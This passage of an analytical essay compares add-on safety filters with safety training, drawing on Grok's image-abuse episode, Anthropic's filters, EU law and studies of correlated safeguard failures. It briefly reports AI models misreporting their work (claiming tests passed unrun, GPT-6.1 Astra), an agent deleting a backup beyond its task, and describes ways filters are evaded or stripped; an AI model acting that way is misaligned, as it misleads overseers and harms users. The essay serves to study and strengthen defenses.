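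The blogger also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model. This matters less when the attacker wants expert help with hacking, because the weaker model can provide less of it. But a weaker model can still delete or leak someone's files if an attacker takes control of an agent that has access to them.

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, works the same way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in how permissive their safeguards are, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic now also uses fallbacks for a narrow set of requests sent to its cheaper models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

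The larger change is in who can legitimately get past the filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes. Checking applicants provides some of the information the classifier lacks about who is asking and why. It does little to help students or independent researchers who have no organisation to vouch for them.

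Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models also provides a little evidence on whether a company with good filters will train its models less carefully. It reports that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and was readier to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so its filters had slightly more misuse to catch. But Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5, and was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. One mixed comparison can't show that the filters made Anthropic careless about training.

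## What happened when Grok's limits were added after the harm?

Anthropic had Fable 5's filters in place when it released the model. The main limits on the image tool in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, came only after people had used the tool to undress women and children in photographs. The limits reduced the flood of sexualised images in public posts on X, Musk's social network. But they didn't cover every app and website where people could use the tool, and Grok still produced such images in most of the attempts Reuters reporters made.

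### The scale of the problem

xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. By the end of that year, people on X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, which was 85% of the chatbot's images, according to Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Oh's count for Grok includes images that were only suggestive. But even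 if only a tenth of those 6,700 images undressed someone, Grok would still have produced over eight times the other sites' average.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a lower share, using a different measure. The European non-profit analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them. About 2%, or roughly 400 images, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure is only a rough guide to the number of children, because a Google vision model estimated the ages and 18-year-olds are adults.

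Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Musk wrote on January 14 that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. Both statements could be true, since an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

### What X changed in January 2026

On January 9 xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. X has subscribers' card details, so in theory it could identify anyone who misused the tool. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He added that identifying offenders afterwards puts no "meaningful limitations" on the model itself. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and one of those targeted, said many of the accounts involved already belonged to verified users. The British prime minister's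 spokesperson said the change turned creating unlawful images into "a premium service".

The change was also narrower than it sounded. TechSpot (2026) reports that it stopped only requests that free users made in public replies to Grok. Those users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app, and the standalone Grok app hadn't changed.

On January 14 X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied to paying users too. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement, which also said that in countries where such images are illegal, X would block all users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing "via the Grok account and in Grok in X". This wording covers X but not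 Grok's own website or app.

| Limit | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| January 9: paying users only | Free users' public requests to Grok's account | Paying users, the editing tools on X's site and app, the standalone Grok app |
| January 14: no editing of real people into revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | Grok's own website, and its image and video tool Grok Imagine |
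| January 14: blocks by country | Grok's account and Grok within X, where the images are illegal | Other countries, and Grok outside X |

As the last column shows, X's main fault was putting its add-on layer on some routes to the image tool and not on others. If a company offers one tool through several apps, a check built into one app covers only the requests made there, and anyone it stops can open another app. A model trained to decline would decline in all of them, but an add-on filter would also cover them all if every request had to pass through it. Anthropic's filters had a similar gap, since they missed the contractor chats that didn't pass through them.

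Outsiders don't know whether the gaps were accidental. xAI marketed "spicy" images as a feature, so it may have wanted looser rules outside X's public posts.

The blocks weren't reliable even where they applied. TechSpot reported that in Britain, which had a block, The Verge could still get undressed images of real women through X's apps and websites with free accounts. On the day of the announcement, Musk asked X users whether anyone could "break Grok image moderation". Anthropic had asked its paid red-teamers to do much the same, but before it released the model to the public.

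### What the tests found

AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19, five days after the announcement. Desmarais reports that the "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and that the researchers found people could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine. This is good evidence that Grok could still produce sexual images, but weaker evidence of abuse, because some of the conversations may have involved invented adults, which the new limits weren't meant to stop, and Desmarais doesn't say what share showed real people.

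The next day Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image. Grok refused and said that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it. But a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is only generated text, and one refusal is weak evidence of how often the safeguards work.

Nine reporters ran the most careful test, described in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, in the US and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the people pictured had not consented.

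The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade them. The warnings didn't stop Grok most of the time, but we can't tell whether they made any difference because the article doesn't give the same breakdown for the ten attempts that failed.

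On January 27 and 28 the reporters tried again and got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%. According to The Independent, Reuters couldn't tell whether the drop came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness. Chance is a plausible explanation, because if the attempts were independent and the true rate hadn't changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. So the second round doesn't show that Grok had improved, although it may have.

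The limits did work on Grok's public account on X, which the reporters found no longer produced the same flood of sexualised images. That matters to victims, because a public post can spread much faster than a picture in a private chat. The limits don't help with pictures posted earlier, and someone can still post a picture from a private chat.

This case doesn't fit well with the idea that add-on layers fail because they lack information. An image tool normally can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to an edit, but in the Reuters test the user told Grok that the person had not. A simple text classifier could have flagged many of these requests, and a model with suitable training should have declined them. Grok lacked a working rule for using the information it already had.

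### Why the rivals' refusals are hard to interpret

The reporters ran the same or nearly the same requests through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None of the three produced any images, and their refusals usually included a warning about consent. This shows that a company could prevent such images in early 2026, at least when users made ordinary requests.

It doesn't show how the chatbots came to refuse these requests. A chatbot's language model may have learned in safety training to decline them. A filter may have blocked the request before it reached the image generator, or checked the picture afterwards. Most likely the companies used some combination, but outsiders can't tell from the replies. The written warnings suggest that trained models were involved, since a filter usually gives a stock message. But a company can also have a language model write the explanation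 after a filter blocks a request or picture.

It is just as unclear why Grok itself sometimes failed to produce the images. Across the two rounds, 24 attempts produced no sexualised image of the person, and Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it didn't respond, produced pictures of different people, or gave a generic error message, which could have come from a filter or an overloaded server.

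The difference between Grok and its rivals may also have more to do with effort than with the type of safeguard. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is a commentator's judgement, and the claim that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails" is an allegation in a lawsuit that Vergnolle cites. But if Vergnolle is right, a company with the same priorities would probably have done poor safety training as well.

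The test also did not measure how many harmless requests the rivals refused. A tool that refused to edit any photograph of a person would have got a perfect score but been useless to someone retouching their own holiday pictures. Nine reporters, rather than determined attackers, tested the rivals. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that people can get round OpenAI's and Google's blocks too.

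### Where the investigations stand

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, before X announced its technical measures. Other governments opened investigations, which have taken much longer.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on January 12 and published an update on October 14 (Ofcom, 2026). According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X. X fixed that, so the rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and X's handling of complaints. A lawyer told Reuters that a company in xAI's position could face "significant fines" if it had not policed its tools properly.

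The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on January 26 it announced an investigation of X. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. The main law at issue is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services before harm occurs.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X acknowledged that people work hard to evade controls on child sexual abuse material, but rated the material's spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Neither X's risk reports nor its limits on Grok covered everything X's users could do with it.

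California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14 into whether xAI had broken state law. Wayne Unger, a law professor, told Reuters that states were more likely to act than the Federal Trade Commission. The federal Take It Down law deals with AI-generated sexual images, but it might not cover the images the reporters obtained, because they had not asked for full nudity or sex acts.

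### The EU's ban on nudification systems

In July 2026 the EU added a ban on "nudification" to its AI Act. The ban applies from December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

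Whether a provider may offer a system depends on two tests, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official text:

1. If producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose, the provider may not offer it at all.
2. If it isn't the purpose, the provider may not offer the system when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

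Whether the ban applies to a general image tool like Grok's therefore depends on the provider's safeguards, but an app built to undress people is illegal whatever filters it has.

The safeguards have to both "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. A company that releases a tool without protection and fixes it after complaints would meet only the second requirement.

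The law is neutral between training and filters. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists examples of suitable measures, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, limits on use and ways to report abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also plan for foreseeable workarounds. Opening a different website is a highly foreseeable workaround, so limits like X's in January would probably fail this test if they were the provider's only safeguards.

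"Sufficiently" doesn't give a numerical threshold, though. A filter that stops 95% of attempts might be adequate for a small service but inadequate for one with millions of users. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Although the ban followed the Grok scandal, it has a large gap. It doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. Most pictures of an adult in a bikini would fall outside it, even if they were humiliating and the person had clearly objected. Some would be covered, because exposed buttocks count as intimate parts. Many of the images from the Reuters test would probably fall outside the ban if a reporter got them today, although other laws on privacy, image rights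 or harassment might apply.

Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The ban also applies to people who use a system to make the material. The provider still has its own duty, whereas website owners bore most of the cost when overlays failed.

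National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's bans. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work, Köver reports. Grok may be an exception, because the July amendments were meant to give the Commission enforcement powers over AI systems embedded in very large platforms such as X.

Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Under the new rules, anyone who does this becomes responsible for the altered system as if it were a new product. The original developer is then not responsible for every later change, but the rule helps victims only if an authority can find whoever made the change.

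### Design first, then added controls

Article 9(5) of the AI Act does rank the ways of reducing risk. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add suitable controls where appropriate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

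Engineers who design machines follow a similar order. Building a saw whose blade nobody can touch is better than selling one with an exposed blade and a warning label. For an image tool, this might mean first leaving sexual images out of the training data and training the model to decline requests for them, then adding a filter for whatever still gets through.

The line between design and added controls is not entirely clear, because Article 9(5) concerns the whole AI system, not just the model inside it. A provider could argue that a filter it planned from the start, and built in so that nobody can switch it off, is part of the system's design. That argument would be harder to make for a filter the provider added after complaints. Providers can also cite the words "technically feasible" to argue that training alone can't yet eliminate a risk.

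None of this applies yet. The July amendments left Article 9(5) unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even after those dates, Article 9(5) is unlikely to cover a tool like Grok's, because a general image generator isn't normally a high-risk system under the Act. Its provider will have to meet the nudification ban's standard of reasonable and adequate safeguards, but can do so mainly by changing the model or mainly by putting filters around it.

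## What can a separate filter not catch, even on a trained model?

A filter that works only from text can't establish who is asking or how they will use the answer. It can also miss things that a more capable model would work out, and it is rarely built to detect a model that oversteps its task. It does nothing once someone removes it. Adding a filter to a trained model still helps, but much less if both fail on the same requests, and language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

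### The same words from different people

Suppose 1,000 people ask exactly the same question about how a mutation affects a virus. Of these, 999 are vaccine researchers and one wants to make the virus more dangerous. A filter that has only the question and the answer must treat all 1,000 alike. If it blocks them, it produces 999 false positives, and if it allows them, it produces one false negative. A different threshold or more training examples won't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes that one person from the researchers.

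Safety training doesn't solve this problem either, since the model has the same text as the filter. Training can teach the model to give only general guidance, but that gives researchers less than they need as well as limiting what an attacker gets. To tell them apart, the company needs information from outside the conversation, of the kind Anthropic's verification programmes for Mythos collect. Without such information, Fable 5's biology filter still diverted virology requests even after Anthropic narrowed the filter.

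Harm can also come from a series of requests that each look innocent. A filter that scores one exchange at a time can't connect them. A company can analyse longer stretches of traffic, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and may find a pattern that no single answer shows. But by then the user already has the answers, and the company has to store many harmless conversations to find the few harmful ones.

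### When the model can do more than its filter

Companies usually keep filters much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can leave a gap that no better filter of the same kind would close.

Their main result concerns filters on requests. It makes four assumptions:

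- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can try requests on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- The filter has to let innocent requests through with high probability, and there are many different innocent requests.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set minimum of computing time to solve. Cryptographers commonly assume that they exist but haven't proved it.

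Under these assumptions, there is at least one language model for which harmful requests can be written in a way that no filter of this kind can tell from innocent ones. A filter that blocked 30% of the harmful requests would also block about 30% of the innocent ones, so lowering its threshold to create a safety margin wouldn't help.

But the theorem proves only that such a model exists. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes the broader claim that the results should hold for any filter-based system, now or in future. The researchers concede in the 2025 paper that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used them, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took more than $60 million.

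*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, gives another reply. An outside body that imposes filters without access to the models needs filters that work on every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule them out. I find this convincing for a regulator who wants a guarantee. But a company that filters its own model needs the filter to work only on that model, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that model is one on which filters fail.

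In the 2026 paper's small experiments, Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. These results mostly show that the two filters were weak. One of the models they protected had 3 billion parameters, fewer than Llama Guard's 8 billion, so the filter wasn't always the smaller program. Against attacks that exploit the gap in computing power, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88%, depending on the variant. ShieldGemma, which already missed most of the known prompts, let through 78% to 92%. These attacks are closer to what the theorem describes, although both filters are far from the best that a large company could run in 2026.

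#### Filters the theorem doesn't cover

The result about requests doesn't apply to a filter with roughly as much computing power as the model. Such a filter would be expensive, and Ball and colleagues point out that the company would also have to make sure the filter was safe.

The theorem also doesn't apply to filters that use the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that a guard outside the model misses a rich source of information about what is happening inside it. But a probe can still miss almost every attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested two probes on an older open model. One separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones very well but blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from an automated attack, and the other blocked none. Anthropic's probes did far better in the company's own tests,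 so the quality of a probe matters.

Ball and colleagues proved a separate result for filters on answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only when judging the harm is too much work for the filter. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Each page might look reasonable, and the harm might show up only after the company had followed the plan for a year. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier to judge, because a chemist could recognise them on reading them. The researchers themselves say that an output filter is trivial to construct when harm is easy to determine, so their theorem has little bearing on the weapons recipes that Anthropic's classifiers were mainly built to stop.

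According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), there are policies that no computable filter can enforce perfectly, regardless of its design or computing power. If any string of text is a possible output, a filter that blocks everything such a policy forbids will also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Those blocked outputs could still be a tiny share of what a model writes in practice, and the theorem gives no rate. The paper recommends specifying a tolerated error rate, along with the kind of use and the kind of attacker it assumes. A buyer could use that specification, whereas a developer couldn't keep a promise to block all harmful content under these policies.

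### Filters that users can remove

All of this assumes that the filter is running. With an open-weight model, that is up to whoever runs it.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, came with a safety filter meant to block sexually explicit images. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter was poorly documented, did not cover violence or gore, and let disturbing images through easily. The paper called for developers to publish and document their filters so that others could improve them. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024) described the safety checker in a popular image-generation library as openly available and proposed a better one.

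Users could have skipped even a better filter, because it was a separate step in a program on their own computers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that filters can be very valuable to release alongside open models, but that users can very easily disable them. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The missing filter is only part of the reason, because people have also retrained these models for that purpose.

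Retraining can also remove trained-in safety. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and say that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both deleting the protective code and reversing the safety training. Undoing good training takes data, computing and some skill, whereas leaving out a filter takes no training. Developers can try to make retraining harder, for instance by filtering the training data.

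Even data filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and others that found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect the details of the method matter, but they can't compare the studies precisely, because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

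#### What open-weight developers do now

The free guard models from Meta, Google and others can run alongside a downloaded model, which is useful when someone other than the user runs the model. A hospital that runs an open model for its staff can send every request through a filter that the staff can't switch off. The filter doesn't protect against someone who downloads the model at home to misuse it.

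For that case, developers have to rely on changes to the model and on caution before release. Casper and colleagues list several approaches under study, including training that resists tampering, safety tests run after evaluators try to remove the safeguards, and releasing a model in stages so that problems emerge while the developer can still withdraw it. It is hard to tell how widely developers use these approaches. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) said in July that public information did not suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested the safety of their models. That November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the technical methods for reducing these risks immature. Practice may have improved since then, and companies may do more testing than they publish.

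### Harmful actions without forbidden words

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up space on a company's server, and the agent deletes the only backup of the customer records. Deleting a file is an ordinary command, and in other circumstances it might be what the user wanted. A filter trained to recognise weapons recipes and malicious software would not flag it.

Misreporting is just as hard for a separate filter to catch. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. If a model writes "All the tests passed" when it never ran them, the sentence contains nothing forbidden, so a person or program has to check whether the tests ran.

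Another kind of filter checks an agent's actions before they happen. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. The rules missed 52.9% on a collection of actions they hadn't been written for, involving cloud services, databases and similar systems.

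These checkers received only the text of the proposed action. They could flag publishing a password as dangerous, but they couldn't determine whether the user had asked for the customer records to be deleted. Giving a checker the user's instructions would help, much as giving Anthropic's classifier both sides of an exchange did. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people rarely list everything they don't want done. For example, a user who asks for more disk space is unlikely to add that the backup should be kept.

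Filters also have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous action an agent might take on a computer without also blocking some safe ones. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous ones. The proof relies on an old result in computing that no program can work out in every case what another program will do. A company can still prevent a particular kind of harm if it is willing to block safe actions too. For example, an agent without permission to delete anything can't delete a backup, but it also can't delete unneeded files to free up disk space.

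### How much does a second layer add?

The limits so far apply to a filter alone. But most people who use a commercial chatbot get a trained model that also has a filter, and a harmful answer reaches them only if both fail.

Suppose safety training stops 95% of harmful requests and a filter also stops 95%. If they fail independently, the share that gets through both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

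Now suppose that half of the requests that defeat the training also blind the filter, and the filter catches 95% of the other half. Then the share is

0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

Out of a million harmful requests, 2,500 would get through in the first case and about 26,000 in the second. Training alone would let through 50,000, so the filter is still worth having in the second case, where it cuts failures roughly in half. Someone who multiplied the two error rates would have expected a twentyfold reduction.

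| Share of training's failures that also blind the filter | Harmful requests that get through both |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.73% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% |

Even when the overlap is small, shared failures make up most of the combined failure rate. In the 10% row, they account for 0.5 of the 0.73 percentage points. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, likewise argues that when each barrier in a physical safety system is reliable, even a fairly small common cause can account for most of the chance that they all fail.

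*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincided perfectly, they would all fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine would add nothing. The paper then examines which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven ways of making a model safe. The cheap methods that fit easily into current training, such as learning from human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and it does not cover filters.

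A filter is likely to miss some of the same harmful outputs that safety training fails to prevent. The filter is often a language model too, and has learned from much the same text. The same company may have chosen the examples for both and overlooked the same situations. Both can also lack the same context. If the model answers an attacker's question about a virus because it looks like a researcher's, the filter has the same reason to let the answer through.

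### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, replacing a filter with a more accurate one could make the filter's mistakes more like the main model's.

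Several studies since then have asked what a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, or contradicted it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

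9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, which is somewhat higher than the figure for these nine models.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can still underestimate how often all of them do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that nearly all models fail on some problems, and that adding a third or fourth model as a check would not help a company with those.

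The overlap between models' errors varies widely with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between models of the same two families on 62 other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On that test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

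None of these results is about harmful requests. Filtering is a narrower task than answering legal questions, and a filter's training may give it quite different blind spots.

#### Tests with actual safeguards

Yang's study of agents' actions comes closer. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of those actions, but both missed 5.2%. Of the 59 actions that got past one judge, 29 also got past the other, almost exactly the one half used in the calculation above. Both judges were Claude models, but Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies.

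The fixed rules combined much better with a judge. In one such pair, both missed the same 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules match patterns in the text and don't use a language model, which may be why they fail on different actions. Yang says only that the study found no sign of overlap, which is weaker than proving independence. In an unfamiliar area, the rules missed half the dangerous actions, so they would let through about half of what the judge misses there.

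Yang also shows that testing one layer alone can be misleading. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but added nothing to a panel of three judges because the panel already caught every action the extra rules newly caught. Someone who already had the panel and chose between products on their separate scores would have paid for an improvement that didn't help the combined system.

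No attacker was adapting to the checkers in that study. Alotaibi and Ahmed did include one, in the form of an automated search for prompts that worked. They put seven safeguards around an older model with 7 billion parameters and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The best single safeguard, a guard model | 3% |
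| All seven | 2% |
| The six others, without the guard model | 57% |
| The best of those six alone | 65% |

Nearly all the protection came from the guard model. The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to be meaningful in a test of this size. The other six helped one another a little, but their combined result was 57%, while their separate results predicted 47%. The stack was also worse for ordinary users than its parts suggested, refusing 83% of harmless test prompts when the separate figures implied 60%.

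The guard model was also weaker than you would think from its 3%. It let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which had a thirtieth of the search budget.

Alotaibi and Ahmed traced most of the overlap to the requests themselves. Some harmful answers were easier to get out of the model, whichever safeguard was in place. Yang similarly found that the difficulty of the action explained between about a third and three fifths of the judges' excess shared failures, depending on the method. So two safeguards with quite different designs can still fail together on the hard cases, which a determined attacker will look for.

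A second filter of the same kind is therefore probably not worth buying for a company that already has a trained model and one filter. A safeguard that fails for different reasons would help more, such as fixed limits on what an agent can delete or a check on who the customer is. None of these studies tested a current commercial model with its own filter, so they don't show whether the real figure is nearer 0.25% or 2.6%.

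### Do filters replace better training?

The calculation also depends on the 95% figure for training staying the same. If having a filter leads a company to put less work into training, that figure will fall, and the filter will have to make up the difference. Critics of accessibility overlays similarly complain that businesses stop repairing their websites once they have an overlay.

AI companies have a motive to rely on filters instead of retraining. Quanta Magazine describes filters as much cheaper and easier to deploy, especially when someone finds a jailbreak after release. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 with a filter fits that description. But using a filter for an urgent repair is sensible, and it doesn't show that anyone then neglected the model's training.

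The evidence is mixed on whether companies that adopted filters have relied on them instead of making the models themselves safer. Casper and colleagues say that leading developers of closed models often combine training, classifiers and enforcement of their rules. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in the model itself, which a company content to rely on filters would have had less reason to do. However, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse.

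Open-weight developers can't count on a filter once people have downloaded the model, so if filters make companies careless, these developers should be the most careful about training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign of unusual care in their testing. That counts a little against the idea, or at least suggests that taking filters away isn't enough to make a company train its models well. But open-weight developers differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in many other ways, including how much they can spend.

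This evidence is indirect and doesn't settle whether filters displace training. Better evidence would come from testing each company's models with the filters off, from before and after the company began to rely on filters, and comparing the results with its spending on safety training. Outsiders would need the company's help for most of that. Anthropic's partners are best placed to start, because Mythos gives them the same model as Fable with looser filters, so they can test whether each new version behaves better than the last.
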